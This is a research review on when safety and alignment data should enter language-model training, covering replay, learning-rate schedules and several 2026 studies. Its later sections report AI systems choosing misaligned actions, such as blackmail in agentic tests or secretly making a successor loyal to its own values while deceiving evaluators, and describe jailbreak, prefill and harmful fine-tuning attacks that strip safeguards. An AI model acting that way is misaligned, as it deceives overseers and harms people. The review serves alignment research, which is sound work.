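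Developers normally use replay to protect what a model already knows. Kotha and Liang asked whether it could also help the model learn the target data. They added general text to the last stage and shortened the earlier stage to keep the total length the same. They express the results as a *data efficiency* multiplier. A value of 2 means the method without the change would have needed twice as many target tokens to reach the same loss.

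| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in midtraining | Best midtraining schedule, with early target data allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The fine-tuning column compares replay with fine-tuning on target data alone, after a full cycle of pretraining. The other two columns compare replay with a stronger baseline, in which pretraining and the target stage share one WSD schedule. Multipliers can look large because loss falls slowly as data grows, so matching even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of extra data.

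Replay helped in every case, even though it made the last stage less like the test. Moving some of the target data into the earlier stage helped further for instructions and mathematics, but not for code. Once 75% of the target data was in the earlier stage, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm.

Changing the schedule helped more than moving the data. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the shared WSD schedule alone had the same effect as using 2.8 times as much target data for instructions, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code. For mathematics, lowering the learning rate over the last 10% of the run worked as well as lowering it throughout with 28 times as much target data. In some of the same researchers' earlier experiments with a cosine schedule, saving the target data for the end was worse than spreading it evenly, which is consistent with Luo and colleagues' findings.

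### Why replay might help the target data

Part of the benefit in midtraining may come from the learning rate. Without replay of general text, 32 passes over 4 million tokens fill about the last 3% of the run, when the rate averages 16% of its peak. If three-quarters of the last stage is general text, the stage is four times as long and starts before the rate begins to fall. The average rate for the target data is then about 60% of the peak.

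That can't explain the fine-tuning results, because the last stage had its own schedule, scaled to the length of that stage. Kotha and Liang suggest two other causes. The loss jumps in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and replay may soften the change or give the model more time to recover. The model may also overfit the small target set. In a simple linear model with 400 parameters, fitting a small set of noisy target examples produced large errors, and mixing in general examples reduced them.

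Overfitting can't be the full explanation either. A penalty on large parameters worked better than replay in the linear model, but weight decay, its closest equivalent in the language models, helped less than replay.

Kotha and Liang then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. One test used human demonstrations of web navigation, which are expensive to collect and much closer to real expert data than the web text in the other experiments. Training on the demonstrations alone gave 32.9% accuracy. Adding general instruction data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than adding demonstrations from a different web-navigation task did. Tuning the weight decay instead improved it by less than 2%.

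The other test used 200 million tokens of Basque, which makes up 0.035% of a large public web crawl. Replaying general web text raised accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%. A wide range of replay shares worked, so developers wouldn't need to tune the share precisely. If half the examples are replayed, fine-tuning takes twice as many steps, but few developers would mind that for a small expert set.

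Many developers fine-tune released models whose learning rate has already fallen to almost zero. Kotha and Liang think that fine-tuning would work better from a checkpoint saved before the rate fell, and they ask those who release models to release such checkpoints too. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this, reporting that supervised fine-tuning works better when pretraining leaves out the decay.

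### When to lower the rate

Luo and colleagues got their best results with the highest-quality data at the end of training, while Kotha and Liang did better with general text mixed into the last stage. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (Wen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the better approach can depend on the learning rate. When the rate fell throughout the last part of training, introducing the high-value data earlier and mixing it with general text gave a lower loss on that data. When the rate was constant, putting all the high-value data in a final stage by itself worked better. The three papers with Luo as an author come largely from the same group.

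Their theoretical model explains this with a version of the summed learning rate. If $\gamma(t)$ is the expert share at time $t$, the summed rate on expert data from time $s$ to the end of the run is

$$R(s) = \int_s^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt$$

$R(0)$, the value over the whole run, determines how much the model learns of what only the expert data can teach. Training also adds random noise to the parts of the model that learn this. Only later expert updates remove that noise, and $R(s)$ determines how much of the noise added at time $s$ they remove.

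With a constant learning rate, the placement of a fixed amount of expert data affects only the noise, not $R(0)$. Putting all the expert data last makes $R(s)$ as large as possible at every moment. If the learning rate is falling, moving some expert data earlier raises $R(0)$, because those examples get larger updates, but leaves less expert data at the end to remove noise. With a steady decay and some further assumptions, the best compromise is to start with general text alone, then mix in a growing share of expert data, and finish with expert data alone.

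Wen and colleagues find in both theory and experiments that if the developer can also choose the learning rate schedule, the rate should start to fall only after training on the expert data begins. The model then learns from some of the expert data at the full rate and uses the rest to converge as the rate falls.

Changing the batch size can have a similar effect. Smaller batches mean more updates for the same number of tokens, which suits expert data if it contains less noise. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the batch size when the curated data arrives, hold it low for a while and then raise it. A model with 15 billion parameters, trained this way on 108 billion tokens of curated midtraining data, averaged 51.5% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 49.8% for WSD and 48.5% for a cosine schedule.

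In a related comparison, cutting and then raising the batch size helped on curated data but not on ordinary pretraining text, where only raising it did slightly better. More updates alone didn't explain the gain, since a constant small batch gave more updates but a lower score. The cut-then-raise schedule made training 10% to 20% slower. There may also be no single best place for curated data, because in part of the accompanying theory it works equally well anywhere in the run once the batch sizes are right.

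### How set size and distance change the answer

These studies all support keeping the rate high until the model has seen a good part of the expert data. Their results differ more on whether to train on expert data alone. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* and Kotha and Liang both report better results on the target data from keeping general text in the mix. Wen and colleagues found that finishing on expert data alone can give the best results on that data if the rate is still high when this stage begins, though it usually makes the model worse at predicting general text.

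Repetition probably explains some of the difference. Wen and colleagues' theory includes noise but not overfitting, so it fits a large expert set that the model sees once or a few times. Kotha and Liang repeated a tiny set dozens of times, and replay helped even when it didn't change the rate at which the model saw the target data. A team with a few million expert tokens is in Kotha and Liang's situation, so replay should be its default.

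The size of the expert set also affects how early to begin using it. Kotha and Liang could move some of their 4 million tokens earlier without harm because the run was short and they held the number of passes at 32. In a run of 200 billion tokens, 32 passes over that set would make up less than 0.1% of the training data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* used shares that repeated its smaller sets more often in long runs, and a late start worked better for its 30-million-token set.

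The findings are harder to reconcile on whether an early start helps more when expert data is further from general text. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, code was the most distant target because their web text excludes pages with curly brackets, but an early start gave it no extra benefit. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, however, code gained the most from being mixed in early and for a long time. For the 1-billion-parameter model in that paper, adding code from about a tenth of the way through pretraining cut the loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888.

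That study had 196 billion tokens of code, about 50,000 times Kotha and Liang's four million, and its cosine schedule put code introduced late at a disadvantage. With so much code, the model could learn features for it over the whole run. Four million tokens may be too few for that when nothing else in the training text resembles them, whereas instruction and mathematics data introduced early can build on what the general text already teaches. If so, a small expert set on an unfamiliar subject belongs near the end, mixed with general text, while a large one is worth introducing early.

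## When safety data should enter training

Most of the timing studies so far measured how well a model predicts text or answers questions. Safety data is meant to change how a model behaves, and developers train behaviour again after pretraining, when they teach the model to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests (*post-training*). The effects of early safety data therefore have to last through post-training or combine with its effects. Several 2026 studies test when to add safety data and reach different answers.

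### Documents about AI systems that behave well

A lot of web text discusses AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. A model trained on this text might come to behave the same way, which OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls "self-fulfilling misalignment".

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens in midtraining. One model was trained on ordinary data. For another, a keyword filter removed most text about AI. Two more were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and either behaves well or misbehaves. Language models wrote these documents, which stand in for expert demonstrations.

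The test consists of 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

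| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI chose it 21% of the time, less often than the ordinary model. Post-training may suppress a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it clearly. That would fit Maini and colleagues' finding that removing harmful text made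 models less safe.

A two-choice test measures which answer the model predicts an AI assistant would give, and a model could answer well but still misbehave during a long task with real tools. The baseline is also hard to interpret. The researchers showed each question with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The ordinary model scored close to that, at 45%, and its answers depended on the order more than those of the other models, so it may have been partly guessing.

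The held-out questions rule out simple memorisation, but they come from a textbook on AI safety and deal with similar risks. A model could do well on them by learning to choose whichever option has the AI defer to people. Tice and colleagues also tried about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI companion, which worked far less well. They suggest that stories contain less information about AI behaviour per token, or that their main documents resembled the test more. Scores on a standard personality test of traits such as agreeableness hardly changed. The documents clearly changed the models' answers to questions about AI risk, but there is much less evidence that they changed the models' general character.

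### Late documents, before and after post-training

Tice and colleagues also varied when the good examples entered training. Some models received them only in midtraining, the last 9% of the run, and others only in a short extra stage of 1 billion tokens, half synthetic documents and half replayed data. Tice and colleagues call this stage the final 1% of training, although 1 billion of 551 billion tokens is about 0.2%. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices on questions with matching documents.

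| When the documents entered | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, with the "harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Short extra stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Before post-training, documents had a larger effect when they were introduced later in training, even though models given them late were trained on only an eleventh as many synthetic tokens. Documents about misbehaving AI followed the same pattern, and misaligned choices rose to 51%, 67% and 73% as the documents were introduced later.

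Recency probably explains much of this, but the learning rate helped too. The researchers raised it back up to three-quarters of its original peak at the start of midtraining and again for the extra stage, so the late documents had the advantage of recency without the usual disadvantage of a low learning rate.

Post-training changed the models' ranking. The model trained with the short extra stage went from making almost no misaligned choices to making them 15% of the time. Tice and colleagues attribute such increases to a mismatch between their post-training safety data, which dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and the synthetic documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking by AI.

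Comparing the "throughout" and "midtraining only" models shows the effect of the early documents best. Both models had the same synthetic documents in midtraining, but the "throughout" model also had 5 billion tokens of them earlier. The early documents brought no improvement before post-training. After post-training, the "throughout" model's rate of misaligned choices without a system prompt was 11 points lower. This suggests that early documents can help good behaviour persist through post-training, although the model from the short extra stage did nearly as well without them.

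These rankings are fragile. In a parallel set of models with AI-related text filtered out, the short extra stage worked best without a system prompt, and including documents throughout training worked best with the "harmless" prompt. The researchers trained each version only once, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

Adding the documents in a late stage is cheaper than including them throughout training. Tice and colleagues estimate that a full run costs about \$35,000, and a developer can repeat the late stage on a finished model for a tiny fraction of that. Adding them late also did less harm to general ability. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 47% for both models given the documents late and 45% for the model given them throughout.

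### The same safety text, early or late

The comparison above changes both timing and quantity. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) kept the quantity fixed. A language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging each by a "constitution", a written statement of the values an assistant should have. The comments averaged 53 tokens and totalled 2.7 billion, about 0.55% of a 500-billion-token run. They are again a stand-in for expert data, although people reviewed samples and helped refine the instructions.

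One model with 3 billion parameters trained on the comments throughout pretraining, while another trained on the same comments only in the final stage. Both then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations written to express the same values.

The early model followed the constitution more closely. It also made better choices in two-option moral dilemmas that the training data hadn't targeted, such as whether to report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. Adding the comments late had little effect on how closely the model followed the constitution and none on its choices in the dilemmas. When the researchers ranked the values behind each model's choices, the early model's top values were truthfulness and justice, and the late model's were learning and creativity.

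The advantage of an early start also grew with scale. On the dilemmas, it was about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. Model size and run length changed together, so it isn't clear which caused the increase.

The late model did better at resisting *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A third model, trained on every comment once during pretraining and again in the final stage, did well on all three kinds of test.

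Late data changed the models' choices a lot for Tice and colleagues but hardly at all for Minder and colleagues. Both used two-option questions, so the test format can't explain the difference. The learning rate may be part of the reason, because Minder and colleagues added the late comments while the rate was falling. Their experiment therefore matched the number of tokens but not their total influence on the model. Content may also matter. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents about AI described choices very like those in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues' comments discussed ordinary web pages, so the model had to apply the comments' values to unfamiliar dilemmas. Late training may be enough to teach a model the answer to a familiar kind of question, but not to teach it a principle.

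### Starting part-way through pretraining

Maini and colleagues included rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags from the beginning of pretraining. Several of the same researchers later varied the starting point in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added the safety data at the start, after 20% of the run or after 60%, training on only safe text until then. They trained a fourth model on safe text alone.

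The researchers tested two ways of generating answers. Ordinary sampling picks each token from the ten most likely ones. *SafeBeam*, the search program from *Safety Pretraining*, drops candidate answers that are likely to lead to the warning tag. The table shows which starting point led to the fewest harmful answers.

| Stage of training | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
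| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20%, possibly 0% | 0% |

The paper is inconsistent about the best time to introduce safety data when the model is sampled ordinarily after the mathematics fine-tuning. In the abstract, it recommends starting after 20% to 60% of training and says the benefits are clearest after harmless fine-tuning. But it puts the best start at roughly 20% in the discussion of the mathematics test, and at 0% or 20% in the chart's caption. The detailed results therefore support a fairly early start for models that will be fine-tuned further, and don't support waiting until 60%.

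SafeBeam depends on the model having learned which text deserves a warning tag, so it makes sense that more practice with the tags would help. A simple classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more easily using the internal activations of models with an earlier start. The exception was an automated attack that added strings of optimised nonsense to harmful requests. Against this attack, SafeBeam worked best with a start at 20% or 60%, while the starting point made no clear difference with ordinary sampling.

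A later start also means less safety data. If safety data makes up a constant share once it enters, the model with the 60% start saw only 40% as much as the model that had it from the beginning. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. However, an intermediate quantity could still be best, which would produce the same results even if timing had no effect. The researchers could have separated the effects of timing and quantity by giving each model the same number of safety tokens and raising their share in the runs that started late.

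The experiment also varied only when the safety data was introduced. In all three runs, the safety data continued to the end of pretraining, so every model had trained on it recently. The results are about how much ordinary training should come first. They can't show whether safety data from the first fifth of a run would still have an effect if the developer then stopped adding it.

### Why early safety data needs matching post-training

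With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four after pretraining. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Beyond Safe Data*, based on an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. Asking what a drug does counts as harmless, and asking which drug causes a particular injury counts as harmful. They removed every statement that directly answered a harmful question and trained a small model on the rest. When an attacker supplied the beginning of the reply, the model still answered 31% of the harmful questions, because it could work backwards from facts about what each drug does. Removing all mention of injuries nearly eliminated these answers, but cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 54%.

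Li and colleagues therefore propose *Safety Reflection Pretraining*, which trains the model to judge text as well as predict it:

1. A program splits each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words.
2. A small safety classifier, standing in for an expert, labels each segment safe or unsafe and names the type of harm.
3. The program inserts the label after the segment, and adds a stop marker if the label is "unsafe".
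4. The fine-tuning answers contain labels in the same format, so the finished model labels its own answer as it writes and stops after an unsafe segment.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They attacked each model by supplying the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The table shows how often each model produced harmful content.

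| Labels in pretraining | Labels in fine-tuning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

Labels in pretraining made no difference against this attack unless fine-tuning used them too. Using labels in fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement, and adding them in pretraining cut the remaining harmful answers by more than half. The model with labels in both stages also recognised 91% of harmful answers, compared with 80% for the model with labels only in fine-tuning.

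Similarly, Minder and colleagues found that their comments helped less when they replaced the matching post-training answers with the original answers from public datasets. Early safety data seems to work largely by making later safety training more effective, provided the two are similar enough. A developer who compares starting points by testing models before post-training could therefore choose the wrong one.

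Li and colleagues didn't vary when labels appeared within pretraining. They suggest that labelling only a later part of the data might be enough for large models, since models with labels only in fine-tuning got much better at recognising harm as model size increased. The method also relies on the company that runs the model to protect it during fine-tuning, by mixing about 30 of its own training examples into each customer's data and starting every reply with the marker that introduces a label. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 7% of the time with those two measures and 79.5% of the time without them.

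### Safety midtraining on a released model

Most developers start from a model that someone else has pretrained. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a midtraining stage of about 200 million tokens to released Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They began with 185,000 prompts, of which 23% were unsafe. For each prompt, the model being trained received a reference answer and wrote a short document covering the goal of the request, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. It then wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and a larger model rejected poor attempts. The model practised this same way of reasoning on both mathematics problems and attempts to steal passwords.

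Before any fine-tuning, the share of attacks that succeeded against the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 34.1% to 6.6%. Across the three model sizes, it fell by between 72% and 81%. General test scores also rose sharply, probably in part because the stage taught the models to answer questions in a chat format.

Zhao and colleagues also midtrained the same models on data from *Safety Pretraining* and *Alignment Pretraining*. They then fine-tuned every version on about 10,000 examples, of which either half or none were safety data. These are the attack success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model.

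| Midtraining data | Fine-tuning with half safety data | Fine-tuning with no safety data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| *Safety Pretraining* | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| *Safety Mid-Training* | 5.5% | 7.6% |

The two older datasets helped only when fine-tuning also included safety data, which again suggests that early and late safety data work best together. The new dataset helped with or without safety data in fine-tuning. But it had an advantage because its prompts included jailbreaks and direct harmful requests like those in the tests, while the *Alignment Pretraining* documents were about AI systems seeking power. The comparison also provides little evidence about how well the older datasets work when added from the start of pretraining, as their creators had done.

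In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the same reasoning examples for either fine-tuning or midtraining. The attack success rate was 22.8% with fine-tuning and 7.5% with midtraining. Both versions started from the same released model, with no other training in between, so the difference must come from how the two procedures train the model, not from when the examples arrived. Midtraining computed the loss on every token, including the prompt, and packed many examples together, while fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the answer. The learning rate and other settings may have differed too. A developer who can't change when safety data arrives may still gain a lot by changing how the model trains on it.

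### Early, middle or late

Starting in the middle of training has the weakest support, because the only study behind it didn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. Whether to start early or late seems to depend on what the developer wants the model to learn.

Adding safety data late in training appears to be enough to teach a model to refuse recognisable attacks, which have fairly clear cues and call for a simple response. Applying a value to an unfamiliar dilemma is harder because the model has to learn what the value implies in many different contexts, and comments spread through 500 billion tokens of pretraining cover far more of these than a short final stage. This would explain why Minder and colleagues found that starting early helped with values but not with jailbreaks, even though the comments were identical. Their result also resembles the pattern for knowledge,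 where a long period of mixing helps a model build general features.

That explanation depends heavily on one study, and the falling learning rate put its late model at a disadvantage. A fairer test would match early and late comments on summed learning rate as well as number of tokens. If the gap on the dilemmas then disappeared, much of the apparent benefit of starting early would be due to the learning rate schedule.

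None of these studies used a truly small expert set. The set in *Safety Mid-Training* has 200 million tokens, more than 250 times as many as LIMA's, and models wrote nearly all the safety text in every study. A team with a few hundred expert demonstrations would first have to expand them with model-written text.

For a developer who is pretraining a model anyway, adding safety data both early and late is a reasonable default. This gave good results on every kind of test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, although the model trained this way saw each comment twice. Developers who aren't pretraining have to add the data late, but they can still raise the learning rate again for the safety stage, mix in general data, and use post-training examples that cover the same risks in the same format.

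## Whether later training erases the effect

A developer who adds safety data to pretraining or midtraining still has to fine-tune the model afterwards, and the fine-tuning examples can't cover every situation the model will meet. Supporters of early safety data say that a model that has already read about a set of values should understand why the examples look as they do, extend them correctly to new cases, and keep the values through later training. Tice and colleagues found that some of the effect lasts through ordinary post-training. Several other studies from 2026 test the claim under harder conditions.

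### Documents that explain the examples

Chloe Li and colleagues made one of the main cases for this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). They trained models on synthetic documents about a *spec*, a written description of how the model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on demonstrations. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues repeated these experiments and compared the results with the original figures.

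One experiment measured how often a model working as an agent takes a harmful action, such as blackmail, when it has a strong reason to. The table shows the original figures for two 32-billion-parameter models.

| Safety training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves and got results within four percentage points of these. The documents made a great difference to Qwen2.5 but mattered much less for Qwen3, because demonstrations alone had already removed most of its bad behaviour.

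The other experiment tested whether documents change what a model learns from the same fine-tuning examples. One set of documents linked a preference for cream cheese to American values, and another linked it to affordability. The fine-tuning examples showed only the preference itself. If the documents guide generalisation, the model trained on the first set should become more pro-American on other subjects, and the model trained on the second should give more weight to low prices.

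Documents about American values could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese examples. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues calculated

$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{examples only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither})$$

where $T$ is the strength of the trait. A positive result means that the documents and examples did more together than the sum of their separate effects. Across six models and two traits, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. Documents can change how a model generalises from examples, but they don't do so reliably.

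Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports stronger results on its own models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Language models, rather than human experts, again wrote both. The rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

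Explanations also mattered in fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens in which an assistant turns down chances to misbehave, in scenarios very similar to the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens it fell to about 1%. The model improved as much with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These conversations were much less like the test, so the model must have learned something more general than how to act in the test scenarios.

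### A dispatcher with two possible motives

In all of these experiments, the later examples mostly agreed with the documents. Baines and colleagues designed a test that let them control how much the two agreed. Their models act as dispatchers in an invented world and choose which crew to send on a trading voyage. A dispatcher can follow a charter, which ranks crews by qualifications and time spent waiting for work, or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

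The training had three stages:

1. Each model read synthetic documents about dispatchers who follow the charter or dispatchers who maximise profit, mixed equally with general text. A control model read only general text. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters and read 190 million tokens of documents (47.5 million unique tokens, four times each).
2. A short stage of instruction training taught the model to answer as an assistant.
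3. The model learned the task from 8,192 example assignments. In the basic version, the charter and profit always favour the same crew, so the examples don't show which motive the dispatcher has.

The researchers tested the models on cases where the two motives favour different crews. After training on the ambiguous examples, the GLM model first trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one first trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So far, this is what supporters of early documents would predict.

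Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflict and the dispatcher clearly follows one of them. The table shows how often each model followed the charter. Gemma 3 12B was trained on 50 million tokens of documents, and the other two models were trained on 190 million.

| Documents | Unambiguous examples | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
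|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% | 43% | 37% |
| Charter | None | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| None | 164 for the charter | 65% | 85% | 77% |
| Charter | 164 for the charter | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| None | 164 for profit | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Charter | 164 for profit | 9% | 5% | 13% |

With 164 profit-seeking examples, the GLM model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. A model that had never been trained on documents about the charter scored 5% after the same examples, so the documents still raised the rate by 8 points, compared with 53 points when all the examples were ambiguous. In the Gemma models, they made no difference. A GLM model trained on far more text about the charter, a billion tokens, still followed it only 17% of the time after the profit-seeking examples.

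The third row shows that, without any charter documents, 164 examples had about three-quarters as much effect on the GLM model as 190 million tokens of documents. On Gemma 3 27B, the examples had more effect than the documents.

Training in the opposite direction gave a less one-sided result. The GLM model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after ambiguous examples and 46% after 164 charter-following ones, while its rate of following the charter rose to 38%. Baines and colleagues call this a reversal, but the model still chose the cheapest crew more often than it followed the charter. The control model followed the charter 77% of the time after the same examples, so the profit documents kept a good deal of their effect. Baines and colleagues found no other case of resistance this strong. Gemma 3 27B, which had also read about profit, followed the charter 78%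 of the time after training on the 164 examples.

A developer who tested the model by asking about its values would have missed the change in its decisions. The GLM model with 2% profit-seeking examples recalled the charter's rules as well as the model with none, gave those rules when asked how it would choose a crew, and stated a preference for following rules over making money about as often. But the synthetic charter documents, which stand in for expert data here, no longer influenced most of its decisions.

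### Why 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens

Only the 164 conflicting examples distinguish the two motives. A model can predict all of the other 8,028 correctly either by following the charter or by minimising cost, so training on them favours neither motive.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such examples can overcome a strong starting preference. Suppose the model has to decide which of two motives produced the answers $y_i$ in its training examples. By Bayes' rule,

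$$\log\frac{P(\text{profit} \mid y)}{P(\text{charter} \mid y)} = \log\frac{P(\text{profit})}{P(\text{charter})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(y_i \mid \text{profit})}{P(y_i \mid \text{charter})}$$

The first term on the right is the preference that the documents created. Ambiguous examples add zero to the sum, however many there are. Suppose a profit-seeking dispatcher would give the answer in a conflicting example 90% of the time, and a charter-following one 5% of the time. Each such example then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 18, so five would reverse the odds even if the documents had made the charter a million times more likely than profit.

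Training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but it favours these examples in other ways too. They have the same form as the test, and they come last. In these examples, the loss covers only the dispatcher's answer, about 2% of the tokens, so nearly all of the training signal concerns the choice of crew. In a document about the charter, the loss covers every word, most of which the model can predict without knowing anything about the dispatcher's motive.

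Two further results show that the calculation is incomplete. In one test, 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. Most of the documents' effect disappeared, although the documents should have decided the outcome if opposing examples simply cancelled. Perhaps the model learned to follow each motive part of the time, as a model that matches frequencies would, because the examples that distinguished the motives were evenly split.

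The other result comes from the repeat of *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which Baines and colleagues replaced some of the demonstrations that clearly supported the spec with ones that broke it. Replacing 2% of the demonstrations (about 200) raised Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%. At 20%, the rate reached 67%, as high as with no safety training. Qwen3 was more robust and became that harmful only when 80% of the demonstrations broke the spec.

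Frequency matching can't explain such a large effect from 2% of the data. Part of the reason may be *emergent misalignment*, in which narrowly bad examples cause broad bad behaviour. This sensitivity to small amounts of data can also help developers, since a few hundred good examples can repair a misaligned model.

The documents did provide some protection in this experiment. With 2% bad demonstrations, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 65% of the time without the documents and 31% with them. Chloe Li and colleagues had reported much flatter curves and concluded that their method resists conflicting data. But their curve for Qwen2.5 started at about 50% harmful actions with no bad demonstrations, which left much less room for the rate to rise. Another chart in the same paper gives 5% for that condition.

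### Rules that fine-tuning never shows

The more ambitious hope for early documents is that they will teach behaviour the developer never demonstrates. The charter has seven clauses that can decide which crew gets a voyage. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models entirely on examples that followed the charter, but only five of the clauses affected the choice in those examples. The other two, a weekly limit on voyages and a priority for crews whose turn had been put off, appeared only in the documents.

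All the models learned the five demonstrated clauses, with or without the documents. On the two clauses that weren't demonstrated, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The documents helped the models generalise, but a safety rule that a model follows half the time is of little use.

About half of the documents contained worked examples of dispatchers applying the charter. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two missing clauses with general descriptions, the benefit shrank in both models. (The paper reports a drop "by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean either the part lost or the part left.) A test of Gemma 3 12B using documents with no worked examples of any clause gave clearer figures. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% when the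 documents included worked examples and 22% with no documents. Much of the apparent learning from principles may therefore be learning from demonstrations in the documents.

A second invented setting gave a worse result, which suggests that fine-tuning can weaken a rule its examples don't use. The researchers wrote documents about a fictional "Python 4", a programming language with odd rules, and fine-tuned models on programs that used four of the rules. In the largest model, use of those four rose from 76% to 91%. Use of four other rules, which appeared only in the documents, fell from 75% to 50%, perhaps because the model learned from the programs that ordinary Python 4 code doesn't use them.

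### When reinforcement learning comes last

Developers now do much of their later training with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and a grader rewards good attempts. Whether the model keeps its early values through this training seems to depend on whether the rewards agree with those values, are unrelated to them or conflict with them.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the case where later training agrees with the earlier training. They took versions of a small Claude model, some trained on the constitution documents and some not, and rewarded all of them for harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents started ahead and stayed ahead to the end.

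OpenAI researchers trained versions of a model similar to the company's o4-mini reasoning model on about 340 million tokens of documents published by Tice and colleagues. One version was trained on documents about AI systems that behave well, another on documents about systems that misbehave, and a third on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with rewards unrelated to the values and no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found. On more realistic tasks, in which the model worked as an agent, the average scores were indistinguishable. In some chat tests, both kinds of document improved behaviour, which suggests that the subject of AI safety mattered more than whether the AI systems in the documents behaved well.

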